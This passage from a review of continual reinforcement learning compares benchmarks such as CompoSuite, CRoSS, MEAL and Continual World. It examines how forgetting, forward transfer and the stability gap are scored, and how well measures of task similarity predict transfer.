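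The count gives all parts equal weight, but they probably aren't equally important. Mendez and colleagues also tested smaller versions of the benchmark that each held one part fixed. A single network trained on many tasks at once did noticeably better when that part was the arm or the objective, which suggests that differences in these parts are the hardest to handle. Two tasks with the same arm may therefore be more alike, for a learner, than two with the same obstacle. The effect might differ when an agent learns the tasks one after another.

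The wall and the doorway in front of the object stand in the same place but block opposite areas. The agent observes only the obstacle's position and orientation, so it needs a description of the task or has to find out by trying which one it is facing. Without that description, two tasks can look the same but require opposite detours, much like the four connected rooms that Kessler and colleagues used to show interference.

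*EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) builds its tasks by combining successive steps instead of parts of a scene. Its smallest unit is a single interaction with an object, such as picking up a cup. A basic household task combines a few of these interactions, and an advanced task combines more. To tidy a room, for example, the agent picks up a book, puts it on a shelf, closes a cabinet and switches off a lamp. The agent does the basic tasks first, and the experimenter then checks whether it can use that experience on the advanced ones.

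This resembles making a CT-graph deeper, but the overlap between tasks is harder to count. The benchmark defines picking up a cup and picking up a book as different interactions, yet an agent that has learned one will probably learn the other faster. Someone therefore has to judge how similar the two are.

### Replacing one part at a time

In the object-pushing benchmark from *CRoSS* (Denker and Gepperth, 2026), consecutive tasks are designed to overlap. A small wheeled robot approaches an object and has to decide whether to push it or stop. The object has one of five shapes, one of five colours and one of six symbols, which gives 150 combinations, called *tracks*. A task consists of four tracks, and each new task replaces one of them with a track the robot has not seen.

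The replaced track is always the oldest, so task 0 contains tracks 0 to 3, task 1 contains tracks 1 to 4, and so on. Two tasks n places apart therefore share 4 − n tracks, and tasks four or more places apart share none.

Apart from those at either end of the sequence, each track stays for exactly four tasks and then never returns. If a random track were replaced instead, some tracks would stay for much longer. Experimenters can also configure the benchmark with one track per task, so that no two tasks share a track.

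Tasks have more in common than shared tracks. Denker and Gepperth number the tracks by the formula 30 × shape + 6 × colour + symbol, where shape, colour and symbol are also numbers. The symbol changes with every track, the colour with every sixth and the shape with every thirtieth. The table, derived from this formula, compares some later tasks with task 0, whose objects are white pyramids with a hashtag, no symbol, an X and an O.

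| Task | Tracks | Tracks shared with task 0 | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | 3 | White pyramids |
| 3 | 3–6 | 1 | Three white pyramids, one pink |
| 4 | 4–7 | 0 | Two white pyramids, two pink |
| 6 | 6–9 | 0 | Pink pyramids with the same four symbols as task 0 |
| 30 | 30–33 | 0 | White cylinders with the same four symbols as task 0 |

Tasks 4, 6 and 30 all have zero overlap with task 0 but resemble it in different ways, so similarity doesn't steadily decrease over the sequence. The symbols, for example, repeat every six tasks.

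In Denker and Gepperth's detailed description, whether the robot should push depends on whether the track number is even or odd. Since 30 and 6 are both even, only the symbol affects this, although they also write that shape, colour and symbol together determine the answer. If the software follows the detailed description, the robot could handle every object after task 2 from its symbol alone, because it has seen all six symbols by then.

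The DQN agent they trained does not seem to have settled on this rule. Its average score on the first task fell from 11.8 to 3.0 after ten tasks and to −2.0 after 70, though the symbols should have kept the same meaning throughout. These averages come from only three runs.

The same suite has a line-following benchmark that also replaces one of four tracks at a time, but differs in what the robot can reuse between tracks. Each track consists of three coloured lines on the floor. There are six colours, and neighbouring lines must differ, which gives 6 × 5 × 5 = 150 possible tracks. The robot follows the middle line and must switch on one lamp in the first half of the track and another in the second. The steering rule is the same on every track, but Denker and Gepperth assigned the lamps at random, so the robot has to learn them anew for each track. A pair of tasks from this benchmark can therefore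 have as many tracks in common as a pair from the other benchmark, yet allow a very different amount of reuse.

The number of tasks is also somewhat unclear. The paper describes 125 tasks for object pushing, but its results table has scores after 150. For line following it describes 150 tasks, but moving a window of four tracks through 150 tracks gives 147, so 150 is possible only if a few tracks repeat at the end.

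CRoSS also has reaching tasks for a robot arm, ten of which are named after tasks in Continual World. These ten are much simpler than the originals. In CRoSS, "hammer" and "window close" are points in space that the arm's hand has to reach. An experimenter could use the distance between two of these points to measure how similar two tasks are. But a reader who saw only the task names might think that results from CRoSS and Continual World came from the same test.

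### Generating tasks at a chosen difficulty

Some benchmarks generate new tasks at random within limits. MEAL, by Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, generates kitchens based on Overcooked, a game in which agents cook and deliver soup together. The generator picks a random width and height for each kitchen, places the pots, ingredients and serving points, adds walls, and then checks that the agents can complete an order. The same seed always produces the same kitchens.

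The experimenter chooses kitchens from three levels. Level 1 kitchens are 6 or 7 tiles wide and high, with an obstacle density of about 15%. Level 3 kitchens are 10 or 11 tiles wide and high, with an obstacle density of about 35%. All tasks in a sequence can come from one level, or the level can rise during training. The experimenter can also repeat a sequence several times, or keep the kitchen and change the agent's partner. Because the software runs fast on a graphics processor, agents can train on 100 tasks in a few hours.

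These settings control how hard the tasks are, but not how similar two kitchens are. Difficulty and similarity also change together. Level 3 kitchens vary more in structure than Level 1 kitchens, and their walls often separate the agents, who then have to pass ingredients over the counters. PackNet's forward transfer was −0.05 on Level 1 and −0.33 on Level 3. It may have been lower on Level 3 because the kitchens were harder to learn or because they had less in common, and the scores don't show which.

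*A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas, 2025) offers a fixed suite of navigation scenarios from video games instead of generating tasks at random. Its agents learn offline, from recorded data, rather than by exploring for themselves.

### Change without separate tasks

All the benchmarks so far divide experience into tasks. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) regard this as a simplification that makes controlled experiments practical. They aim for an agent that learns throughout one uninterrupted life, with no resets and no signal when a task begins or ends.

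AgarCL, introduced in *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2025), comes close to these conditions. It is based on the online game Agar.io, in which players control cells that grow by eating pellets and smaller cells. An agent that gets eaten starts again as a small cell, but the game continues and the cell that ate it keeps the mass it gained.

Much of the change comes from the agent's growth. A cell's speed is 100/mass^0.439, so a cell with a mass of 1,000 moves about a fifth as fast as a new one with a mass of 25. The agent's view also widens as it grows, and larger cells lose mass faster. A strategy that works for a small cell may therefore fail for a large one, even though the game's rules stay the same.

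In AgarCL, an experimenter can change how much the agent needs to keep learning by adjusting the number of pellets, how often they reappear and the number of computer-controlled opponents. Forgetting, as defined so far, requires training to move on from a task, which never happens in AgarCL. Mohamed and colleagues instead trained agents with PPO for 32 or 48 million steps, stopped their learning and let them play on. With eight opponents and plenty of pellets, the frozen agents did well at first but then collapsed, which did not happen with four opponents.

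This shows that the environment can punish an agent for not learning, but it does not reveal what the agent would have reused. For more specific questions there is a set of small games. Six of them vary three factors:

- whether the pellets lie along a path or at random
- whether cells lose mass over time
- whether the agent starts small or large

In the simplest game, DQN, PPO and SAC all performed about as well as a human player. Adding mass loss cut their scores to roughly half the human level. Mohamed and colleagues tuned and tested the algorithms on each game separately. Combining the games into a sequence of related tasks would produce another ordinary benchmark with boundaries between tasks.

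### Which benchmarks put a number on similarity?

In the table below, "before training" means that an experimenter can calculate the number from the design of the tasks.

| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Adjustable factors | Number of tasks | Number for similarity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual World | Catalogue of 50 robot tasks | Choice and order of tasks | 10; CW20 repeats them | Yes, after training on pairs of tasks |
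| CORA | Atari, Procgen, MiniHack and a home simulator | Choice of sequence; in CHORES, the room, task type or object | 6, 6 and 15, plus four CHORES sequences | No |
| LIBERO | Templates from descriptions of human activity | Positions, objects or goals | 130 | No |
| COOM | Eight Doom scenarios | Appearance, or the whole scenario | 4, 8 or 16 per sequence | No |
| CompoSuite | Combinations of four parts | Arm, object, obstacle, objective | 256 | Yes, before training: 0 to 3 shared parts |
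| CRoSS, wheeled robot | 150 tracks in each of two benchmarks | One or four tracks per task | 125 for pushing, 150 for line following | Yes, before training: 0 to 3 shared tracks |
| MEAL | Randomly generated kitchens | Size, obstacle density, partners | No fixed limit; up to 100 in the main tests | No |
| AgarCL | One continuing game | Pellets, opponents, rate of renewal | No separate tasks | No |

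## How are retention and transfer turned into numbers?

Testing an agent at intervals during training produces a learning curve for each task, so a sequence of 20 tasks produces 20 curves. Researchers reduce these to two or three numbers for a results table. They use several metrics to do this, which can rank the same agents in opposite orders. Some metrics share a name but measure different things.

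### Continual World's formulas

Wołczyk and colleagues score each task by its success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot arm reaches the goal. Let pᵢ(t) be the success rate on task i after t steps of training. CW20, the main sequence, has N = 20 tasks. The agent trains on each for Δ = 1 million steps, so training ends at T = 20 million. The benchmark has three scores:

- **Average performance** is the mean success rate over all tasks when training ends: P(T) = (1/N) Σ pᵢ(T).
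- **Forgetting** is the success rate on a task right after its own training, minus the success rate at the end of the sequence: Fᵢ = pᵢ(iΔ) − pᵢ(T).
- **Forward transfer** compares two areas under learning curves: FTᵢ = (Aᵢ − Bᵢ) / (1 − Bᵢ). Aᵢ is the area under the agent's curve during its million steps on task i, divided by Δ. Bᵢ is the same area for the single-task reference, an agent that learns only task i from scratch.

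The published forgetting and transfer scores are averages over the 20 tasks. Backward transfer would appear as negative forgetting, but Wołczyk and colleagues found no substantial cases of it.

Dividing by Δ makes each area the mean success rate during training on the task, so it reflects both how fast the agent learns and how well it ends up doing. An agent that succeeds half the time from the first step has an area of 0.5, and so does one that always fails for 500,000 steps and then always succeeds.

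### The same loss can give very different transfer scores

The denominator, 1 − B, is the most that an agent could improve on the reference area, B. If earlier training reduces the area on a new task by 0.1, forward transfer is −0.1/0.5 = −0.2 when the reference area is 0.5, and −0.1/0.1 = −1.0 when the reference area is 0.9.

The score is at most 1, which an agent reaches by succeeding at every attempt from the start. An agent that never succeeds gets the lowest possible score, −B/(1 − B), where B is the reference area. This is −1 when B is 0.5 and −9 when B is 0.9. The formula would divide by zero if B were 1, so Wołczyk and colleagues left out trivial tasks.

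A single easy task can therefore dominate the average. If an agent scores 0.2 on 19 tasks and fails completely on one with a reference area of 0.9, it scores −9 on that task, and its average is (19 × 0.2 − 9)/20 = −0.26. A reader would conclude that earlier training usually hurt this agent, although it helped on 19 of the 20 tasks.

The score also depends on how well the reference performs. An agent with an area of 0.6 scores 0.2 against a reference of 0.5. If better tuning raises the reference's area to 0.65, the same agent scores −0.14. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the learning algorithm's settings.

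### How the scores disagree on CW20

Wołczyk and colleagues tested seven methods and fine-tuning on CW20, with 20 seeds each. Besides EWC and PackNet, they included three methods that penalise changes to the weights. L2 protects all weights equally, while MAS and VCL each decide differently what to protect. Perfect Memory stores all past experience and keeps training on it. A-GEM uses stored experience to adjust updates that would interfere with earlier tasks.

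| Method | Average performance | Forgetting | Forward transfer | Success right after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| L2 | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 | 0.45 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 | 0.62 |
| MAS | 0.51 | 0.00 | −0.52 | 0.51 |
| VCL | 0.48 | 0.01 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 | 0.19 |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

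The last column, which is not in the published table, adds average forgetting to final average performance. Under the formulas, this sum equals the mean success rate at the end of each task's own training.

Fine-tuning has the worst average performance and the best forward transfer. It learns new tasks almost as well as PackNet (0.78 against 0.80) but then forgets nearly everything it learned. Its forward transfer is indistinguishable from PackNet's because their 90% confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

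L2 is on the other side of the stability–plasticity dilemma. It forgets only 0.02, but its success rate right after training is just 0.45.

An agent can get a low forgetting score because it learned little, and one that learned nothing would get a perfect score of 0. Perfect Memory's forgetting score was 0.07, compared with 0.73 for fine-tuning, but Perfect Memory had only reached a success rate of 0.19 to begin with, so it lost more than a third of what it had learned. L2 lost about 4%.

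Average performance is harder to misread, since an agent has to both learn tasks and remember them to score well, but it does not show whether earlier tasks helped with later ones. Wołczyk and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise average performance, so some methods might transfer better with other settings.

Judging whether 0.20 is a good transfer score requires knowing how much transfer was possible. Wołczyk and colleagues estimated this from their tests on pairs of tasks. For each task in the sequence, they took the highest transfer from any single earlier task, counted the first task as zero, and averaged the results. The resulting *reference forward transfer* for CW20 is 0.46, more than twice what any of the methods achieved. An agent could exceed this value by combining knowledge from several tasks. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports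 that a later method, ClonEx-SAC, reached 0.54, with a final success rate of 87%.

Transfer fell for every method in the second half of CW20, even though that half repeats the first ten tasks and would be expected to show more transfer. Fine-tuning's score dropped from 0.32 to 0.08 and PackNet's from 0.21 to 0.17. The networks may have lost plasticity, but exploration is another possible reason. At each change of task, the agent empties its store of past steps and usually starts with random actions, which lowers its early success rate. When Wołczyk and colleagues kept the store or let the agent explore with its current policy, transfer from a task to itself improved. An agent that has kept useful knowledge can therefore still have a low transfer score, partly because of how it collects data.

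Forgetting can also reduce transfer. Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents on sequences of three tasks in which the first helped with the third. An interfering second task reduced this benefit, even when the agents used methods designed to prevent forgetting.

### CORA: scoring without a single-task reference

Training a separate agent on every task roughly doubles the computation. Powers and colleagues avoid this by comparing the agent's score on a task before and after it trains on a different task.

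Let r(i, j) be the agent's return on task i at the end of its training on task j, and let M(i) be its highest return on task i at any point in the run. CORA's two formulas are:

- **Isolated forgetting**, where task i comes before task j: [r(i, j − 1) − r(i, j)] / |M(i)|
- **Zero-shot forward transfer**, where task i comes after task j: [r(i, j) − r(i, j − 1)] / |M(i)|

Powers and colleagues divide by the best return because a good score in one Atari game may be terrible in another. They then multiply the results by 10 to make the tables easier to read, so a forgetting score of 5 means a drop of half the best return.

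"Zero-shot" means the agent has not yet trained on the task. If an agent starts a new task with no success but learns it in half the usual time, its zero-shot transfer is 0, but its forward transfer, as Continual World defines it, is positive. Zero-shot transfer would make little sense in Continual World because every new task gets an untrained output head.

Dividing by the best return exaggerates small changes when an agent barely learns a task. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 gives a forgetting score of 5, while a fall from 1.0 to 0.6 gives 4. Returns were low on CHORES, the household tasks, where CLEAR's transfer scores ranged from −1.1 to −4.7. Powers and colleagues warn that the measures mean less when returns are this low.

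CORA's formulas have also changed. In the first version, from October 2021, Powers and colleagues measured forgetting from the agent's best result at the end of any earlier task, and transfer from the score of the untrained agent. Those earlier formulas count a lasting change again after every later task. Suppose an agent scores 0.8 on its first task, falls to 0.2 after the second and stays there after the third. The old formula gives a forgetting score of 7.5 after both the second and third tasks, while the new one gives 7.5 after the second and 0 after the third.

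The published results changed a lot between versions. On Atari, the forgetting score of IMPALA, the algorithm with no protection against forgetting, fell from 5.6 to 2.3. On MiniHack, its forgetting score fell from 2.8 to 0.3 and its transfer score from 4.3 to 0.6. The change of formula may not explain all of these differences, since the revised MiniHack results also come from ten runs instead of five. MiniHack still shows more transfer than Atari (0.6 against 0.1), but the gap is much smaller than in the first version. Someone who compares a new method's score with results from the wrong version could mistake the effect of the formula change for an improvement in the method.

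### The Lifelong Learning Machines measures

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started its Lifelong Learning Machines programme in 2018. Five teams built systems for very different settings, including a driving simulator, a drone simulator and the strategy game StarCraft II. The programme therefore needed measures that did not depend on the environment. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes five such measures. Some use a single-task reference, which the paper calls a single-task expert.

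| Measure | How it is calculated | Value for no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later test score on a task minus the test score after the most recent training on it | 0 |
| Forward transfer | Test score on a task not yet learned: after training on another task ÷ before | 1 |
| Backward transfer | Test score on a task already learned: after training on another task ÷ before | 1 |
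| Relative performance | Total score during training on a task ÷ the reference's total over the same amount of training | 1 |
| Sample efficiency | (Peak score ÷ reference's peak) × (reference's time to peak ÷ agent's time to peak) | 1 |

A value above the threshold in the last column counts as evidence of lifelong learning. Baker and colleagues note that this standard is demanding, because any forgetting puts a system below the threshold for performance maintenance. Only 3 of 18 system configurations were significantly above that threshold, while 13 were significantly above the one for forward transfer.

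Benchmarks use these names differently. In this set, forward transfer measures how much earlier training helps on a new task before the agent trains on it, as CORA's zero-shot transfer does. Relative performance is the closest match to Continual World's forward transfer, since both compare learning curves with a single-task reference.

Forward transfer alone can miss a component's benefit. META-KFO, a component of one of the programme's systems, was designed to speed up learning on new tasks. When it was tested on classifying household objects, its forward transfer was exactly 1.00, meaning no effect, because it could not help until the system had seen data from the new task. But its relative performance was 2.38 and its sample efficiency 3.40, both far better than the reference.

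Relative performance and Continual World's forward transfer can even rank two drops in performance differently. The table shows both metrics for a drop of 0.1 in area, assuming the agent and the reference train for equally long.

| Reference area | Agent's area | Continual World's forward transfer | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.13 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
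| 0.9 | 0.8 | −1.00 | 0.89 |

The drop on the hardest task is the worst by relative performance, because the agent lost half of the reference's score, but Continual World's formula gives the worst score to the easiest task, where the loss is as large as the biggest possible gain over the reference. Neither measure is wrong, but a method that does badly on easy tasks will look better under relative performance.

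Ratios also become unstable when scores are close to zero. A rise from 0.01 to 0.03 gives the same forward transfer as a rise from 0.3 to 0.9, and a rise from zero has no defined ratio. Baker and colleagues therefore offer the *contrast* as an alternative, (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the score after training on the other task and b is the score before. It is defined when b is zero, but then any improvement gets the maximum score of 1. They reported ratios in their case studies because contrasts are harder to interpret.

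Baker and colleagues expected some of their measures to be closely related, but found only weak correlations. Performance maintenance and backward transfer, which both track how performance on old tasks changes, had a correlation of 0.33. The highest correlation between any two measures was 0.45, for forward transfer and relative performance. These weak correlations support reporting several measures, though noise in the results may have lowered them.

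None of the five measures accounts for how much computation a system uses. In a rough comparison of early versions of the systems, processing one unit of experience took 1.27 to 2.53 times as long with several tasks as with one.

The measures don't account for task similarity either. Baker and colleagues write that a realistic upper limit for a sequence would have to reflect the difficulty and similarity of its tasks, and they left this for future work. Without such a limit, a forward transfer of 1 is as hard to interpret as a lack of transfer between two Atari games. Continual World's reference forward transfer is an attempt at such a limit, but it requires many extra training runs.

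### What happens between the tests

Continual World's forgetting score uses only two points on each task's success curve. If an agent's success rate on an old task falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when a new task begins and then returns to 0.9, its forgetting score is 0. For a robot that has to work while it learns, the temporary failure could be serious.

In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022), De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars found that such drops are common in image classification and named them the *stability gap*. They tested networks after every update instead of only at the end of each task. To measure the worst case, they took the lowest accuracy on each old task since the network had learned it, and averaged these minimums. On a sequence of 20 tasks, a network with replay had a final average accuracy of 32.9%, but its average minimum was 0.5%. Testing only once every 1,000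 updates missed the deepest drops and gave an average minimum of 3.6%.

*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) describes the same sharp drops in a network that kept training on all the data from every earlier task, so a shortage of old data is unlikely to be the only cause.

Reinforcement learning researchers had little chance of noticing this. CORA plots scores throughout training, but on Atari and Procgen it tests the agent only every 250,000 steps and smooths the results with a moving average over a window of 20, which would hide a brief drop. If the window is 20 tests, it spans 5 million steps, which is how long the agent trains on one Procgen game in each pass.

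In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) looked for the gap with much more frequent tests. They used two simple balancing problems, CartPole and InvertedPendulum, in which four numbers describe the state. For each task, they multiplied these numbers by a different random *orthogonal matrix*, which rotates or reflects the state but preserves distances and angles. The agent received the four transformed numbers and three more that identified the task. Rewards, transitions and actions stayed the same, so the tasks differed only in their observations.

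The agents learned three tasks in sequence and kept training on the old ones, with each update using equal amounts of experience from every task so far. Pusch and colleagues tested all tasks every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps after each task change, and every 250 steps after that. They ran four algorithms with 50 seeds each: DQN and a discrete version of SAC on CartPole, and SAC and DDPG, another algorithm for continuous actions, on InvertedPendulum.

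With all four algorithms, performance on old tasks dropped sharply after at least one task change, then partly or fully recovered. At each change, Pusch and colleagues had cleared the agents' stored experience and reset the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. Either step could have caused the drops, but the drops also appeared in runs without either step.

Pusch and colleagues also checked whether the network had to get worse at the first task while learning the others. They tested networks at points along the straight line between the weights from the end of each task. For both versions of SAC, performance on the first task stayed high along this line, even though it had dropped during training. Training could therefore have followed a path that avoided the drop. The result was less clear for DQN and DDPG, whose performance also dropped along the line.

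These experiments are small, with three tasks and only one kind of change. They show that the gap can occur in reinforcement learning, but not how large it would be on robot-arm tasks or video games. They also don't test how the gap depends on task similarity, since every new task came from the same kind of random transformation.

Introducing new tasks more gradually may reduce the gap. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tried this in image classification by slowly increasing the weight of examples from the new task, which made the temporary drop much smaller. A score based only on performance at the end of each task might not reflect this improvement.

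Measuring recovery is harder than measuring final performance. Baker and colleagues designed a measure called *performance recovery*, which tracked whether a system needed less training over time to return to its old score after a drop. They abandoned it because some systems never fully recovered, and because noisy scores made it hard to tell when the others had. Using the lowest score avoids having to define recovery, but reinforcement learning results vary from episode to episode. The more often an experimenter tests an agent, the more likely one test will be unusually bad by chance, so minimum scores are comparable only if the tests are equally frequent and equally long.

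## How is task similarity measured, and does it predict transfer?

A transfer score is hard to judge without knowing how much the tasks have in common, and few benchmarks allow a simple count of shared parts. Researchers have therefore proposed many general measures of task similarity. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) divides them into two groups. *Model-based* measures compare the tasks' states, actions, transitions and rewards. *Performance-based* measures compare how well agents perform on the tasks.

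Visús and colleagues also describe an ideal measure, for which a smaller distance between two tasks means more positive transfer between them. It should be available before the transfer, or at least during it, so that an agent can use it to choose what to reuse.

### Comparing the tasks

*Compliance* is a model-based measure. The experimenter records steps (state, action, next state and reward) from both tasks. For every step from the new task, they estimate the probability that the old task would have produced it. The average of these probabilities is the compliance, and 1 minus the compliance can serve as a distance.

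A simpler model-based measure averages the squared difference in reward between two tasks over every state and action. In the CT-graph, this measure ignores how much the routes to two goals overlap. Moving the goal changes the reward at two end states, so all 28 pairs of goals in a depth-3 graph are the same distance apart, even though the routes to LLL and LLR share two turns and the routes to LLL and RRR share none. Compliance has a similar weakness here, because nearly every step looks the same whichever end state holds the reward.

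*Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines similarity in more detail, treating rewards and transitions separately. It measures how much the reward for each state and action differs between tasks. It also distinguishes tasks with identical transitions from tasks whose transitions differ too much for knowledge of them to be worth transferring. In the second case, an agent might still reuse what it knows about rewards and relearn the rest.

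### Comparing the agents

The most direct performance-based measure is the *reuse gain*. The experimenter trains one agent on the new task from scratch and another that starts with knowledge from the old task, then compares their starting scores, final scores, total rewards or learning times. Visús and colleagues consider this the best way to measure similarity, but useless for choosing what to transfer, because the experimenter can measure the gain only after the transfer.

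An online version estimates the gain earlier, while the agent is learning the new task. The agent tries each of its old policies for a few episodes and uses the average reward as the estimate. This works poorly when rewards are rare. If the goal is at LLR, an agent that follows its old route to LLL earns 0, the same as if the old route had nothing in common with the new one.

*Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) describes a test for supervised learning that requires one trained network per task instead of one per pair of tasks. The experimenter trains a network on task A for five epochs, measures its error on task B without further training, and compares this with the error expected on a random task with the same kind of inputs.

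Model-based measures can be computed in time to guide transfer, but Visús and colleagues know of no guarantee that the most similar task will be similar enough to help. They also doubt that a single best measure exists, because how useful a measure is depends on how the agent transfers its knowledge.

### State distances helped, but task distances did not

Ashcraft, Ewulum and colleagues (2022), in *Structural Similarity for Improved Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, put a model-based measure to the test. Their algorithm, SS2, compares every state in one task with every state in another:

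1. It calculates the distance between two actions from the difference in their expected rewards and the difference in where they lead. The experiments gave these two parts equal weight.
2. It calculates the distance between two states by pairing each action in one state with the closest action in the other, and taking the worst of these matches.
3. It repeats both steps until the numbers settle, because the distance between two actions depends on the distances between the states they lead to.

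The tasks were small mazes with random obstacles. In each of eight conditions, Ashcraft and colleagues generated one target maze and 100 source mazes, varying maze size, reward size and whether the start and goal could move to other corners. They trained an agent on each source maze, then used its learned action values to initialize a new agent on the target maze. For each state in the target maze, the new agent copied the values from the most similar state in the source maze, after matching the actions as well.

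In its first 2,500 steps, the new agent completed on average 84 to 87% as many episodes as an optimal agent, depending on the condition. The figure fell to 50 to 76% when values were copied without matching the actions. The best results with an earlier measure of state distance were 14 to 46%, and a control that treated all states as equally similar never averaged more than 11%.

Ashcraft and colleagues then reduced the table of state distances to one number for each pair of mazes in two standard ways. The Hausdorff distance depends on the worst-matched state, and the Kantorovich distance is the average distance between matched states, taken over all the states. A useful distance would have a strong negative correlation with transfer. For the most successful transfer method, the correlations across all conditions were 0.01 and 0.10.

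One reason may be that transfer was good whatever the distance. In small mazes with fixed corners, the results for the 100 sources had a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points, so there was almost no variation for distance to predict. Some less successful methods showed negative correlations within single conditions, but the strongest, −0.49, came from a method that reached only about 3% of optimal performance.

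The state distances were useful because the agent could use them to decide where to put each piece of knowledge, and a single number for the whole task loses this information. SS2 also requires complete knowledge of both tasks, and its results change with modelling choices, such as whether walking into a wall counts as an available action.

### Fine-tuning from every task to every other

Wołczyk and colleagues measured transfer directly for the ten robot-arm tasks in CW10. They trained a network on one task, fine-tuned it on a second, and compared its learning curve with that of a network trained from scratch. They did this for all 100 ordered pairs, including each task followed by itself. The table below summarises the resulting *transfer matrix*. The last column assumes that the agent learns the tasks in the order shown.

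| Second task | Average transfer from all ten tasks | Transfer from itself | Highest transfer from an earlier task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 0.14 | 0.42 | None |
| Push wall | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.13 (hammer) |
| Faucet close | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.64 (hammer) |
| Push back | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.76 (push wall) |
| Stick pull | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.24 (hammer) |
| Handle press side | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.48 (hammer) |
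| Push | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.19 (stick pull) |
| Shelf place | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.58 (hammer) |
| Window close | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.42 (push) |
| Peg unplug side | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.81 (push) |

Most of the transfer was positive. Of the 100 values, 17 are below zero, and only four of those have a 90% confidence interval entirely below zero. In 13 of the 17 cases, the second task is push or push wall.

Transfer depended much more on the second task than on the first. Average transfer has a standard deviation of 0.21 across second tasks and 0.07 across first tasks. By a rough calculation from the published values, the second task accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the matrix and the first for less than a tenth. The particular pairing and chance account for the remaining quarter or so. Push back, for example, gained from every task that came before it, so a high score on it is weak evidence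 that it is especially similar to the task before it. The scoring formula may add to this effect, because tasks differ in how much room they leave for improvement.

Transfer can also depend heavily on which task is learned first. Learning push first gave a score of 0.81 on peg unplug side, but learning peg unplug side first gave −0.28 on push. A distance that is the same in both directions, like the ones between mazes, can't predict both results.

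Surprisingly, the matrix shows weak transfer from some tasks to themselves. Push followed by push scored −0.01, even though the two tasks are the same. In eight of the ten cases, the highest transfer came from a different task, though some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Wołczyk and colleagues traced much of this to the emptied replay buffer (the agent's store of past steps) and the 10,000 random actions at the start of each task. Keeping the buffer raised average transfer from a task to itself from 0.38 to 0.58, and skipping the random actions raised it to 0.61. For push, keeping the buffer raised the score from −0.03 to 0.64. The new output head made no difference to average transfer, which was 0.38 with or without it.

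The tasks in each of these pairs stayed the same, so the change in score came entirely from the learner. Similarity measured this way therefore depends on the learner as well as the tasks. If an experimenter uses one algorithm's transfer matrix to choose "similar" tasks, another algorithm may gain little from them.

### The reference value for Continual World

Wołczyk and colleagues calculated their reference forward transfer, RT, from this matrix. If FT(tⱼ, tᵢ) is the transfer from task tⱼ to task tᵢ, the value for a sequence of N tasks is

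RT = (1/N) Σ max FT(tⱼ, tᵢ),

where the sum runs from the second task to the last, and the maximum is over all earlier tasks j < i.

The last column of the table lists these maximums for the first ten tasks of CW20. They add up to 4.25, an average of just over 0.42. When the ten tasks repeat, the agent has already seen all of them, so each maximum is taken over all ten scores and the average rises to about 0.50. Averaging the two halves gives the published value of 0.46. Real agents instead showed less transfer in the second half than in the first.

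RT is not an upper limit fixed by the tasks, partly because it comes from the same fine-tuning runs in which the buffer was emptied. A learner that explored better after a task change would probably have a higher RT on the same sequence.

### When built-in similarity paid off

The CT-graph offers a clearer case because the experimenter can build the overlap into the tasks. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues trained agents on two tasks at each depth from 2 to 5. At depth 5, a random agent finds the reward once in 177,147 (3¹¹) episodes. An agent that already knows when to wait and when to turn only has to guess five turns, so it succeeds once in 32 episodes.

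Only one method learned all eight tasks. It combined the masks from earlier tasks with a new one, weighting them equally at first and adjusting the weights during training. Its forward transfer was 0.79. EWC with separate output heads learned the tasks of depth 2 and 3 but failed on the deeper ones, and its forward transfer was 0.10. Agents that learned each mask independently also failed on the later tasks, so learning those tasks required reusing what was learned on the shallower graphs.

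The experiment shows that reuse made the hardest tasks learnable. It has no comparison sequence with unrelated tasks before the depth-5 ones, so it does not show how the benefit changes as the tasks become less similar.

A second version of the method gave the new mask half the total weight at the start and divided the other half among the old masks. It had higher forward transfer than the first on CT8, where only the goal moves (0.67 against 0.46), but lower forward transfer when the graphs grew deeper (0.48 against 0.79), and it only partly learned the depth-4 tasks. A likely reason is that a new mask adds randomness to the agent's actions, which helps when previously learned behavior leads to the wrong goal but hurts when the agent must get eleven actions right in a row. The best amount of reuse may therefore depend on the kind of similarity between tasks as well as the degree.

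Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues also found that an agent trained on either CT8 or ten MiniGrid navigation tasks gave all its masks nearly the same weight, or *mask coefficient*. They suggest that the earlier tasks were equally useful, perhaps because all of them taught the agent to navigate. But the weights started out equal, so the result could also mean that training hardly changed them. The CT8 goals are also not equally similar when measured by the number of turns they share.

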